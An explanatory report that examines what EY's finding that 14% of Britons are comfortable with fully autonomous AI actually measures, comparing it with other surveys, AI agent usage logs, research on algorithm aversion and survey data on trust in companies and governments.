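Sellers can also restrict what agents do. United Airlines said it would block agents from its ticket booking systems, and Amazon doesn't allow personal agents to buy on its site, according to UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-agent purchases*. A traveller might give an agent complete freedom to buy a ticket, but the seller could still refuse to deal with it.

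### What respondents may have pictured

EY's respondents answered months before OpenAI announced Dots or Wallet. Few could have based their idea of a fully autonomous agent on long experience with one. Some may have thought of an app that fixes a billing error, others of a driverless taxi, and others of a machine that nobody can switch off. EY's scenarios ranged from applying discounts to making investment decisions.

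Two people with the same attitude to AI could have given EY opposite answers if they pictured different tasks. Both might be happy for an agent to buy a £30 train ticket unprompted, provided they could cancel it, but refuse to let one invest their savings. If one thought of the ticket and the other of the savings, only the first would say they were comfortable. People may also disagree about whether a system with a spending limit or an off-switch is fully autonomous.

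If most respondents took "fully" literally, the 14% figure understates how many would be comfortable with agents like Dots, which users can restrict and stop. If most were thinking of something closer to a standing order, it overstates how many would give up control of important decisions. A more precise question would specify the task, the amount at stake and how the user could stop the agent. For example, it might ask whether people would be comfortable with an agent buying them a £60 train ticket without checking first, if they got a receipt at once and had an hour to cancel.

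## What the 14% figure measures

EY worded the 14% result in two ways in its UK release. In the summary line at the top, 14% "are comfortable with fully autonomous AI", while in the body, 14% "would be comfortable relying on" such systems. Relying on a system is a stricter test, since someone may not mind sharing the road with driverless taxis but still refuse to ride in one. The release omits both the question wording and the answer options, so either phrase could be a paraphrase.

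A percentage like this usually combines several answers, so its meaning depends on the choices people were given. If EY offered five, from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", the 14% probably includes everyone who chose either of the two comfortable answers, and the other 86% includes people who chose the middle one. EY may also have set a higher threshold. In its Australia and New Zealand report, the charts on how helpful AI was for various tasks counted only the answers "very" and "extremely" helpful. If EY treated comfort the same way, the 86% also includes people who were moderately comfortable.

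Many people choose a middle answer when they can. In June 2026, ONS found that 37% of adults in Great Britain neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them, while 36% agreed. EY left neutral answers out of its 2025 charts on comfort, but judging by the remaining figures, they came to about a quarter. For an AI doctor giving basic consultations, 37% were comfortable and 38% uncomfortable, which leaves 25%.

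EY's Australia and New Zealand report includes other British results from the 2026 survey, such as Britain's sentiment score (57 out of 100) and support for stronger rules on AI (81%). But it gives no British figures for the use of agentic AI or for the ten delegation scenarios, which would help most in interpreting the 14%.

### A comfort question, a usage figure or a scenario?

The simplest reading is that EY asked people how comfortable they would be relying on fully autonomous AI, and 14% gave a positive answer. An independent poll makes that level believable. In December 2025, while EY's survey was under way, YouGov asked UK adults how far they trusted AI to make decisions or take actions. Only 1% trusted it a lot and 13% somewhat, which also makes 14%. (YouGov's list of key findings gives 18% instead, without explaining the difference.)

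The figure could also be the share of Britons who had already used autonomous AI. Agentic AI was one of the seven types in EY's question about use, and the results for several other markets are close to 14%, including Ireland (EY, *How AI users in Ireland are shaping the next phase of adoption*, 2026) and Canada (EY press release, 2026).

| Market | Had used AI that acts for them | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
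| Eight "pioneer" markets, such as India and China | 24% | 6,039 |
| All 23 markets | 16% | 18,152 |
| Singapore | 15% | 502 |
| Ireland | 14% | 510 |
| Australia | 14% | 1,019 |
| Canada | 13% | 1,018 |
| New Zealand | 10% | 1,003 |
| Norway | 10% | 504 |

The samples are too small to distinguish Singapore, Ireland, Australia and Canada from one another. EY's publications on all six countries include the share who had used autonomous AI, and none gives a general comfort figure similar prominence. The UK release gives a comfort figure but not the share who had used autonomous AI.

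The release also uses "comfortable" loosely elsewhere. EY wrote that British respondents were "most comfortable adopting AI" where it could improve response times (59%), value for money (52%) and reliability (35%). In the Australia and New Zealand report, the same three items appear in a question about the benefits people expect when organisations use AI. The British percentages almost certainly come from that question, which does not ask about comfort. EY's Irish article is similarly ambiguous. Among figures on use, it reports that only 8% "would trust" an AI agent to buy a product for them. The equivalent figure in EY's Singapore release is the 7% who "have relied on" AI agents to buy products.

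On the other hand, 14% would be a high rate of use for Britain. EY puts Britain in a "lagging" group of markets, where an average of 11% had used autonomous AI. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are in the same group, so the remaining members, including Britain, must average about 10%. Britain could still be at 14%, but that would put it near the top of its group for autonomous AI even though it is near the bottom of the whole survey for use of any AI.

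A third possibility is that the figure comes from the ten scenarios in which EY asked whether people would want AI to act for them, assist them or stay out of the task. EY sometimes also describes these answers as comfort. The British 14% could be the result for one scenario or an average of several. Across all markets, 14% preferred autonomous AI for investment decisions, but that match is weak evidence because EY presented the UK figure as a British result. In April, EY also reported that 14% of survey respondents worldwide had let AI choose a financial services provider for them.

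EY could clarify what the 14% measures by publishing the survey question, or the British results for agentic AI use and the ten scenarios. If 10% of Britons had used agentic AI, for instance, the 14% could not be a usage figure. Readers could also roughly estimate Britain's share of autonomous AI users from a chart in EY's global report, where the size of each market's bubble represents that share, by comparing Britain's bubble with those of Australia and New Zealand, whose shares are known.

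EY describes the figure as measuring comfort with relying on such systems. Nothing it has published shows that this label is wrong, so it is the natural description to use until better evidence appears. But the phrase should not be read as a quotation from the questionnaire.

### The ten scenarios

EY's scenario question is more informative than the 14% figure because it specifies the task. The table gives the averages for all 23 markets. The last column shows the share of people who preferred AI to act autonomously, among those who would use it for the task.

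| Task | Autonomous AI | AI as an assistant | Would not use AI | Autonomous share among those who would use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% | 44% |
| Resolving customer service or billing issues | 34% | 41% | 25% | 45% |
| Home security system | 30% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Setting up a new health or fitness device | 27% | 44% | 30% | 38% |
| Health decisions based on data from a wearable device | 21% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
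| Online shopping for household items | 19% | 46% | 35% | 29% |
| Digital avatar in online meetings | 19% | 30% | 51% | 39% |
| Discovering new food or personal care products | 19% | 58% | 24% | 25% |
| Navigating a motor vehicle | 15% | 52% | 34% | 22% |
| Financial investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% | 21% |

These figures come from the Australia and New Zealand report. EY's global report puts the share refusing AI for health decisions at 35%, not 30%, which makes that row add up to 104%. The global report also introduces the scenarios as evidence about people who had not yet used autonomous AI, but according to the chart notes in the Australia and New Zealand report, the percentages are of all respondents.

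The short labels can make the tasks sound more or less serious than they were. EY's global report describes the autonomous version of "health decisions based on wearable data" as an AI assistant that automatically books doctor's appointments, which most people can cancel. The label alone suggests that software might choose a treatment. The "home security system" EY described would lock the doors and notify the authorities of unusual activity, which is more serious than its label sounds.

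The scenarios also measure preference, which is narrower than comfort. A shopper who likes to check each discount before using it would choose the assistant, even if they were comfortable with automatic discounts. So the share of people who would accept autonomous AI for a task could be well above the share who preferred it.

### Why people delegate some tasks more readily

EY's explanation is that people are readier to let AI act when little is at stake and they can easily undo a mistake. That fits both ends of the table. A shopper who gets the wrong discount loses a few pounds and can see the error on the receipt. An investor may lose thousands with no way to get the money back, and a driving mistake can kill someone.

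The reasoning can be written as a rough rule. A person has reason to delegate a task when

*S* + *H* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Here *S* is the value of the effort saved, *H* is the harm the AI prevents by acting at once, *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause and *r* is the share of that loss the person can recover. Suppose the AI makes a mistake 5% of the time. If a wrong discount costs £10 and the shopper can recover 80% of it, the expected loss is 5% × £10 × 20%, or 10p, which is less than the time saved is worth to most people. If a bad investment costs £2,000 and none of it is recoverable, the expected loss is £100. These invented amounts show why the same error rate might be acceptable for the discount but not for the investment.

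EY's explanation covers only the right-hand side of the rule, and home security shows why the left-hand side matters. A false alarm could bring the police to the house, and a door that locks at the wrong moment could shut out a child. EY's Canadian release includes home security among decisions that are easy to review, reverse or correct, which is true of a locked door but hardly of a call to the police. Yet 30% preferred an autonomous system, more than for any other task except discounts and customer service. An alarm is most useful when the owner is asleep or away, so waiting for approval could defeat its purpose. People are also used to burglar alarms, which have sounded without anyone's permission for decades.

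Household shopping is low-stakes and most items can be returned, but only 19% preferred autonomous AI for it, and 35% would not use AI at all. Unlike an agent that applies discounts, a shopping agent spends money. It also has to choose the brand of coffee someone likes and buy washing powder only when they need it. Returning the wrong item takes effort, and some people enjoy choosing. For discovering new food and personal care products, only 24% refused AI, but 58% wanted it as an assistant, the highest share for any task. People seem happy to get suggestions as long as they make the choice.

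For meeting avatars, 19% of respondents preferred autonomous AI, the same share as for household shopping, but for a different reason. Half wanted no AI in the task at all. Among the rest, 39% preferred autonomous AI, almost as high a share as for discounts. That share may be high partly because EY described an avatar that attends while its owner is away, which is hard to imagine as merely assistive. Most of the resistance is probably to sending a digital double to meet other people, however much control its owner has.

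The order of tasks also differs between countries. In Singapore, 44% wanted AI to handle customer service problems without their involvement, compared with 33% who wanted it to apply discounts. A billing error is unlikely to be much less serious there than elsewhere, so people's experience with local companies and their call centres may matter as much as the stakes.

### Comfort by task in 2025

In its 2025 survey, EY asked people directly how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI. Across the 15 countries, 64% were comfortable with AI predicting emergencies and 63% with AI protecting them against fraud. Fewer were comfortable with AI evaluating insurance or fraud claims (46%) or with an AI doctor (37%).

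Low stakes can't explain why people were most comfortable with AI dealing with emergencies and fraud, since both are serious. EY's explanation was that people accept AI more readily when it monitors or prevents something, and become wary when it handles personal data or makes decisions about them. Two other pairs of results support this. 60% were comfortable with AI preventing crime, compared with 45% for AI making legal decisions, and 57% were comfortable with AI predicting health problems, 20 points more than for the AI doctor.

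These results do not mean that most people were comfortable with autonomous AI. EY described the emergency and fraud uses as "agentic", but a system that predicts a flood only warns the emergency services, and people then decide whether to evacuate a street. Fraud protection can be autonomous, but the system belongs to the bank and only guards against fraud. Someone can be comfortable with that and still refuse to give a personal agent their bank card.

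### General and specific questions

People who picture a driverless car or an emptied bank account when they read "fully autonomous" will probably say they are uncomfortable. A question about automatic discounts rules out both and includes a benefit. Some people may also take the general question to cover every task, and answer yes only if they would be comfortable with the most dangerous one.

British answers about shopping show how much trust in AI can differ between general and specific questions. YouGov found that only 21% of Britons trusted AI in retail. When it asked about particular tasks, 66% trusted AI to compare prices, 54% to help them find items, 43% to suggest personalised deals, 42% to recommend products, 30% to handle customer service and 11% to place orders. Those six figures average 41%, about twice the general figure, so people did not answer the general question by averaging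 their views on the tasks YouGov later listed. Many had no firm view, with 29% neutral and 13% unsure. A specific question can also get a lower figure than the general one, as the question about placing orders did.

Other British research has found that people tend to answer more favourably when a question names a use. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that surveys by DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute found people felt more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. The Tony Blair Institute is a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, but it did not conduct these surveys.

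The kind of judgement a question asks for also matters. EY asked about comfort in 2025 and helpfulness in 2026 for several of the same tasks.

| Task | Comfortable, 2025 | "Very" or "extremely" helpful, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting emergencies | 64% | 43% |
| Protecting against fraud | 63% | 50% |
| Predicting health problems early | 57% | 43% |
| Evaluating claims | 46% | 38% |
| AI doctor for basic consultations | 37% | 27% |

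All five figures are lower in 2026, by 8 to 21 points. Much of the drop is probably due to the wording, because "very helpful" is a stricter standard than "comfortable". Some of it could also reflect a real change in opinion or the different mix of countries, since the 2026 averages cover more countries and leave out Australia and New Zealand. An AI doctor comes last on both measures, so the ranking of tasks is more dependable than any single percentage.

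Asking people to choose a form of AI also changes the result. In 2025, 54% were comfortable with AI optimising their navigation or driving. A year later, only 15% preferred autonomous AI for navigating a vehicle, while 52% preferred an assistant. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first question could cover a map app, while the second made respondents choose between help with driving and a car that drives itself.

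YouGov's December poll shows how wording affects results, even among the same respondents. While 14% trusted AI to make decisions or take actions, 72% said they would never trust it to act on their behalf unless they approved each action first. The other 28%, twice as many as expressed trust, did not rule it out, though some may have been unsure. A newspaper could accurately report either 14% or 28% as the share of Britons open to autonomous AI.

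### The other 86%

The 14% figure does not show that the other 86% of Britons are uncomfortable with autonomous AI. Other UK surveys with a similarly small positive share illustrate why. In April 2026, *AI Consumer Research*, a survey for the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked 5,026 people with a bank account whether they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. YouGov asked separately about comfort with financial advice from AI.

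| Survey and question | Positive | Negative | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: trust AI to decide or act | 14% | 60% | 26% |
| FCA: give AI real-time access to financial data | 13% | 70% | 17% |
| YouGov: comfortable with financial advice from AI | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| EY: comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI | 14% | Not in the release | Not in the release |

If EY asked a similar question and its respondents divided in roughly the same way, between 60% and 70% of Britons were uncomfortable with the general idea and most of the rest had no clear view. That would still be a large majority, though well short of 86%.

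Many of the other 86% would probably let AI act for them in some tasks. In Australia, where attitudes to AI are slightly less positive than in Britain, 32% preferred AI to redeem discounts automatically. If the British share were the same, at least 18% of Britons would want AI to do this but not be among the 14%. Others in the 86% may use chatbots regularly but want to make the final decision themselves. EY's figure doesn't distinguish them from people who want nothing to do with AI.

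If the 14% is a usage figure, the other respondents had not knowingly used an agent in the second half of 2025, when few consumer agents were available. Their answers would not show whether they were willing to try one.

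## What people do when they can delegate to AI

In EY's survey, 14% of Britons said they were comfortable with full AI autonomy. That is a stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose or accept, rather than a revealed preference, meaning what their actual choices show they want. The figure is useful for forecasting delegation only if people who say they are comfortable go on to delegate more than people who don't.

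EY's data on what people do with AI are self-reported and come from the same questionnaire as its data on their preferences, although its global report argues that adoption depends on "what people do, not what they say". The table lists the four kinds of delegation EY highlights, next to the share who preferred autonomous AI in the most similar of its ten scenarios. The Australian and New Zealand figures come from EY's report on those countries, where attitudes to AI are closer to Britain's than the market average is.

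| Reported use in the past six months | All markets | Australia | New Zealand | Preferred autonomous AI for a similar task, all markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI refilled a shopping cart or made purchases | 11% | 10% | 7% | 19% (household shopping) |
| An AI agent bought products | 10% | 7% | 5% | 19% (household shopping) |
| AI managed finances or did banking without intervention | 11% | 7% | 6% | 14% (investment decisions) |
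| Used a self-driving vehicle | 9% | 6% | 3% | 15% (navigating a vehicle) |

In every row, fewer people reported delegating than liked the idea. We would expect this when few suitable products exist, because people can't use a service they can't get, even if they want to. The averages don't show whether the people who liked the idea were the ones who delegated. EY could check, because the same respondents answered both questions. Even a strong link wouldn't show that liking the idea leads people to delegate, since using an agent may make people comfortable with it.

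### Testing the self-reports

The vehicle figure is the easiest to check because driverless taxis ran in very few places in the second half of 2025. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carried paying passengers without a driver in five American metropolitan areas, including Phoenix and San Francisco. Similar services ran in several Chinese cities and, from November, in Abu Dhabi. Trials elsewhere were small or kept an operator on board.

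Only three of EY's 23 markets therefore had a driverless taxi service of any size. EY gives each market equal weight, so if all the reported rides had been in those three, the share of their respondents who had taken one would have to average

9% × 23 ÷ 3 = 69%.

That is impossible for services limited to a few cities. Even if the 9% were a share of only the people who had deliberately used AI for energy or mobility (about 59% of respondents), the three markets would still need to average about 41%.

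Most of the 9% who reported using a self-driving vehicle must have meant something else. EY's item read "Using a self-driving vehicle", which its global report expanded to "a self-driving vehicle or taxi". Many respondents probably counted driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. Tesla released such a system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025. A Sydney commuter might also have counted the city's driverless metro trains.

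Careless answers also distort survey results more when the behaviour is rare. If 4% of respondents ticked half the boxes without reading them, an activity that nobody had tried would still score 2%, which is most of New Zealand's 3%.

The shopping and banking figures probably have similar problems, though they are harder to test. Respondents could mistake a monthly coffee subscription for AI that refills a cart, or an app that moves spare change into savings for AI that manages money. *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, points out that anyone with a Direct Debit has already delegated a recurring payment. EY's figures are better read as the share of people who believe AI has acted for them, which will include many who only used ordinary automation.

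### What company records show

Usage logs don't depend on memory or on what people think AI is. Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can click, type and fill in forms. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified every request that 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent gave it between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. Most of the team worked for Perplexity.

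Shopping appeared in 10% of requests, compared with 36% for productivity tasks such as editing documents and 21% for learning and research. Even when the subject was shopping, travel or money, people mostly asked for information. One request could include several tasks, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Subject of the request | Most common task | Asked the agent to buy, book or trade |
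|---|---|---|
| Goods | Search for products: 72% | Under 5% |
| Services | Search for services: 55% | 20% |
| Flights and other transport | Search: 93% | 10% |
| Lodging | Search: 93% | 6% |
| Restaurants | Search: 74% | 25% |
| Investments and banking | Summarise investment information: 75% | 8% |

Another 20% of the requests about goods included adding products to a cart, which leaves the payment to the user. Restaurants had the highest booking rate, and a table is usually free to reserve and cheap to cancel. Purchases, bookings and trades together made up at most about 1.3% of all agent requests.

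These are shares of requests, whereas EY counted people. Someone who made 99 searches and one purchase with Comet would count as one of EY's agent shoppers. The logs therefore can't disprove the 10%, but they do make it look high. EY's 7% for Australia would mean that AI agents had bought something for roughly 1.5 million adults there, at a time when Comet had only millions of users worldwide, many of whom never tried its agent.

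OpenAI's records show that agents had spread unevenly by the middle of 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI agent first made for programming that people also use for documents and data. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts held through an organisation and close to 100% of OpenAI's workers. The number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January.

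The few individuals who used Codex used it heavily. It produced 16.5% of the output from personal accounts across ChatGPT and Codex. If 1% of users accounted for that, each generated about 20 times as much with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. The 1% figure understates the use of agents in general, because ChatGPT has some agent features and other companies sell agents. Johnston and colleagues all worked for OpenAI, some as paid contractors.

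*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. Some tools only read or analyse information, while others take actions, such as editing a file or sending money. The share of downloads that went to tools that take actions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

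Most of that growth had little to do with household shopping. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, and most of the tools that take actions served medium-stakes work such as editing files. But tools for financial transactions were growing fast, and Stein tested a way of tracking them with the UK's financial authorities. Some of the downloaded tools may never have been run.

### How habits change with experience

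Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. Its findings appear in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* and in a repost, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

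These users moved from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stopping it when something looked wrong. On the ten-level scale, they went from level 5 to about level 7. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes the change to trust, which is plausible, but convenience could have the same effect. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges in its study that part of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to suit them. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it early, which would make the remaining experienced users a more willing group.

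Later records will be harder to interpret because Anthropic made automated checks the default on most plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A person who leaves the agent to work after that change may never have changed the setting.

### Purchases and payments in Britain

There is no public count of purchases by AI agents in the UK, but retailers have given estimates. In a survey of 100 senior finance, payments and risk leaders at British online retailers in early 2026, 58% believed that transactions started by AI had already reached their sites, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*. One purchase would be enough to make that belief true, so the figure doesn't measure how common such transactions are. Merchants estimated that 3% of transactions involve AI agents, Retail Times reported.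 That could include cases where an agent compared prices before a person paid, and shops can't always tell an agent from a human customer.

British payment systems were barely ready for agents when EY did its fieldwork. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* dates the launch of Visa's programme for agent payments, which included the UK in its first phase, to March 2026. In November 2026, the FCA was still talking to companies that wanted to offer personal agents to British consumers, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in finance found in July that the rules assume a person approves each payment.

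The same review found that one in five UK adults was open to AI making decisions for them, and GoCardless reports that demand was strongest for complex or high-stakes choices. EY found almost the opposite, with automatic discounts at the top of its list and investments at the bottom. Both could be right, because someone who finds pensions confusing has more to gain from help with a pension than with a voucher, and may want that help but refuse to let software move the money. GoCardless expects people to hand over recurring bills before one-off purchases, which would benefit its recurring-payments business.

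### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have tested whether people will delegate forecasts to a statistical model when they are paid for accuracy. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict business students' performance from their applications, which the model could also do. Only some participants first saw the model make forecasts, including its mistakes. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

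About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, and many people rejected it even after seeing this. This tendency to abandon a program after seeing it make mistakes, even when the alternative makes worse ones, is called algorithm aversion.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use a model's forecasts when they had a little control over them. Participants predicted school pupils' test scores and could either use a model's forecasts or make their own. Only about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In a further experiment, a limit of two points worked about as well as a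 limit of ten, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the reverse of aversion. Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was the same number for everyone, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

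weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Someone who guesses 70 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. On average, people gave advice a weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. This preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

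The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they received advice but made the final decision themselves, as users of assistive AI do. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to a forecaster, which is closer to delegation. This fits EY's finding that most people who would use AI for a task prefer it as an assistant.

Research on newer AI suggests that the task matters as well. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 studies. People favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't depend on their individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a person. That could help explain why EY's respondents would rather delegate a billing dispute than the choice of new food, though both have low stakes.

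Claude Code's experienced users must have seen it make plenty of mistakes, yet they gave it more freedom. If seeing errors simply put people off, they would have given it less. But they could interrupt the agent at any moment, which is more control than Dietvorst's adjustable model allowed, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong flight has less chance of fixing the mistake, so a few early errors could put more people off consumer agents.

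### Driverless taxis in Britain

A driverless taxi makes the choice to delegate unusually clear, because the passenger either gets in or doesn't. The government plans to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's legal framework for such vehicles, fully into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, the government brought forward the start of small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026. On that timetable, late 2026 falls in the pilot period, when a driverless taxi service needs a special permit and consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

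London attracted the most interest. Uber announced a pilot there with Wayve, a British self-driving software company, and Waymo said in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in the city during 2026. EY's British respondents could not have taken a driverless taxi under any of these plans in the six months the survey asked about.

In a 2024 YouGov survey, 37% of Britons expected to feel very unsafe in a driverless car. In the US, a 2025 study of robotaxis by J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in one were confident in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with about one in five of those who had not. A smooth ride probably reassures people, but the most nervous never book one, so the gap exaggerates how much a ride would change the average person's mind.

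### How far early users can stand for the public

EY calls its early adopters and the countries with the most AI use "previews" of how quickly norms can change. The first users of Perplexity's Comet were an unusual group. At launch, Perplexity gave access only to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. It added subscribers paying $20 a month in August. Over the full study, 28% of the agent's adopters worked in digital technology. Across countries, adoption had a strong positive correlation with income per person.

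Yang and colleagues report that the average member of the first group, with access from 9 July, made nine times as many agent requests as the average person who got access on 2 October. Much of that difference is probably due to time, since the first group had up to 105 days to make requests before the study ended and the last had about 20. Per day of access, the early users made about 1.7 times as many requests, which is still a real gap but suggests that later users weren't so different once they had the product.

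Even the later adopters had chosen to install an AI browser. Claude Code users are even less like the average consumer, since Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Studying these groups can show which tasks users hand over first and how they supervise an agent once they know it, but not how many unwilling people will change their minds. In both Australia and New Zealand, 49% of EY's respondents would not use AI at all to shop for household items, and people like them hardly appear in any company's logs. A better test for Britain would be to ask a random sample of adults how comfortable they are, offer them all the same agent, and record what they let it do over several months.

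## Trust in AI systems, companies and government

EY says Britons are reluctant to rely on autonomous AI because trust has not kept up with the technology. Its main British evidence is that 43% of respondents trust companies, and 41% trust governments, to look after the data that AI systems use. These figures measure trust in institutions to protect data, which is only one of many things people might trust them to do, and not trust in AI itself.

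### What trust means

Much of the research on trust in organisations builds on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A customer who leaves their savings in a bank and rarely looks at the account trusts the bank in this sense.

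In their model, people judge others on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is wanting to do good to the other person beyond one's own profit, and integrity is keeping to principles the other person accepts. A bank might be excellent at stopping hackers and follow its privacy policy exactly, yet have a chatbot that steers customers towards its most profitable loans. It would score well on ability, fairly well on integrity and badly on benevolence. People also differ in how readily they trust others they know little about.

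Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) applied the idea to machines. They focused mainly on calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what a machine can do. A driver who follows a satnav into a flooded lane trusts it too much, and one who ignores its accurate warning about a closed road trusts it too little. Trust should also vary with the task, which Lee and See called functional specificity. If a chatbot is good at converting recipes to metric units but bad at tax rules, someone who trusts it equally for both is wrong about at least one.

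A percentage alone can't show whether trust is too low. If companies protect data badly, 43% trust is too high. By Lee and See's standard, raising trust is an improvement only where the organisation deserves it, whereas EY presents low trust as a gap for organisations to close.

Trust also differs from comfort, which is a feeling. A nervous flyer may be sure that the autopilot will land the plane safely and still be miserable throughout the flight. Reliance is behaviour. A tenant whose council has closed its phone line may have to report a broken boiler to a chatbot, even if they expect it to lose the report. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or system that someone might trust. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiment, most people rejected a forecasting model after seeing its mistakes, but it was more trustworthy than they thought, since it still beat the human forecasters.

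### The chatbot, the bank, the developer and the regulator

Suppose a customer asks their bank's chatbot whether there is a fee for going overdrawn. The chatbot may get the fee wrong. The bank may keep the conversation and use it to sell the customer a loan. The company that built the underlying AI model may change it and make its answers worse, and the regulator may not notice any of this. A customer who has checked the fee against the bank's price list can trust the answer but still not trust the bank with the conversation.

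EY asked who should be accountable for AI's decisions. Outside Australia and New Zealand, 24% of respondents chose regulators or oversight bodies, 23% the organisation that built the system and 22% the one that deployed it. But its questions about trust covered only "companies" and "governments", so some respondents may have been thinking of AI developers such as OpenAI and others of businesses that use AI, such as their supermarket.

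The government question is easy to misread because governments both regulate AI and use it. EY asked about trust in governments to protect data used by "their AI systems", which concerns governments as users of AI, such as a tax office that uses it to check returns for errors. Someone might trust the tax office with their records but doubt that ministers can control AI companies, or the reverse. However, EY's UK release presented the 43% and 41% as trust in "the institutions responsible for governing AI", a role the question didn't cover.

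EY came closest to asking about developers when it asked whether AI made in other countries is just as trustworthy as AI made at home. In Britain, 35% agreed, 27% disagreed, and more than a third had no clear view. Many of the AI products Britons know best, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, come from American companies. But a person who distrusts foreign and domestic AI equally could also agree with the statement.

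For its global report, EY also asked people whether they trusted organisations to follow their own AI principles, which is almost entirely a question about integrity. Across all the markets EY surveyed, 48% said they did.

### How the claim about data grew

The statement that EY put to respondents was narrower than the versions that reached the British public.

| Where the claim appeared | What people trusted companies to do |
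|---|---|
| EY, survey statement | "Protect my data used by their AI systems" |
| EY, UK release | "Manage AI‑related data effectively" |
| City AM | Manage AI-related data effectively |
| ITPro | No particular task: 43% "trust companies using AI-powered services" |

In its UK release, EY dropped the word "my" and referred to managing data instead of protecting it. Managing data effectively could include keeping it accurate, deleting it on time or choosing what to train a model on. A hospital could manage its data effectively for research while patients worry about who else can see their records.

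ITPro's version dropped the mention of data for companies but kept EY's data wording for government. Trust in companies that use AI could extend to fair prices, good products and the treatment of staff. A shopper may be happy for a supermarket to use AI to predict how much milk to order but still not trust it with a record of everything they buy.

EY used narrower wording in Canada, close to the survey statement. Six days after the UK release, it reported that 39% of people trusted companies to protect data that AI uses (EY, 2026).

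The percentages count people who agreed or strongly agreed. The other 57% in the company question include people with no opinion, so the result does not mean that most Britons distrust companies with their data. The two-point gap between companies and governments is too small to show that Britons trust one more than the other.

### Britain among the 23 markets

Britain is near the bottom of EY's table for AI use but in the middle for trust. It ties with Ireland and the United States for 11th on trust in companies, at 43%, and with South Korea for 14th on trust in governments, at 41%. The samples are too small for exact rankings, and Britain could plausibly rank from about 8th to 18th on trust in companies.

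The table shows nine of the markets. The sentiment score, out of 100, is EY's average of four answers about comfort with AI, its effects on the respondent, its effects on their country, and excitement about its future.

| Market | Sentiment score | Trust companies with data | Trust governments with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 86 | 76% | 77% |
| Mexico | 76 | 58% | 43% |
| South Korea | 72 | 38% | 41% |
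| Singapore | 69 | 56% | 72% |
| Japan | 66 | 30% | 25% |
| Germany | 62 | 49% | 47% |
| UK | 57 | 43% | 41% |
| United States | 57 | 43% | 37% |
| Australia | 52 | 39% | 43% |
| Average of all 23 | 65 | 47% | 48% |

Britain was a little below average on both questions because a few markets raised the averages. In Saudi Arabia, India, the United Arab Emirates, China and Singapore, more than 70% trusted the government with data. Across the other 18 markets, trust averaged 42% for companies and 40% for governments, and Britain was slightly above both.

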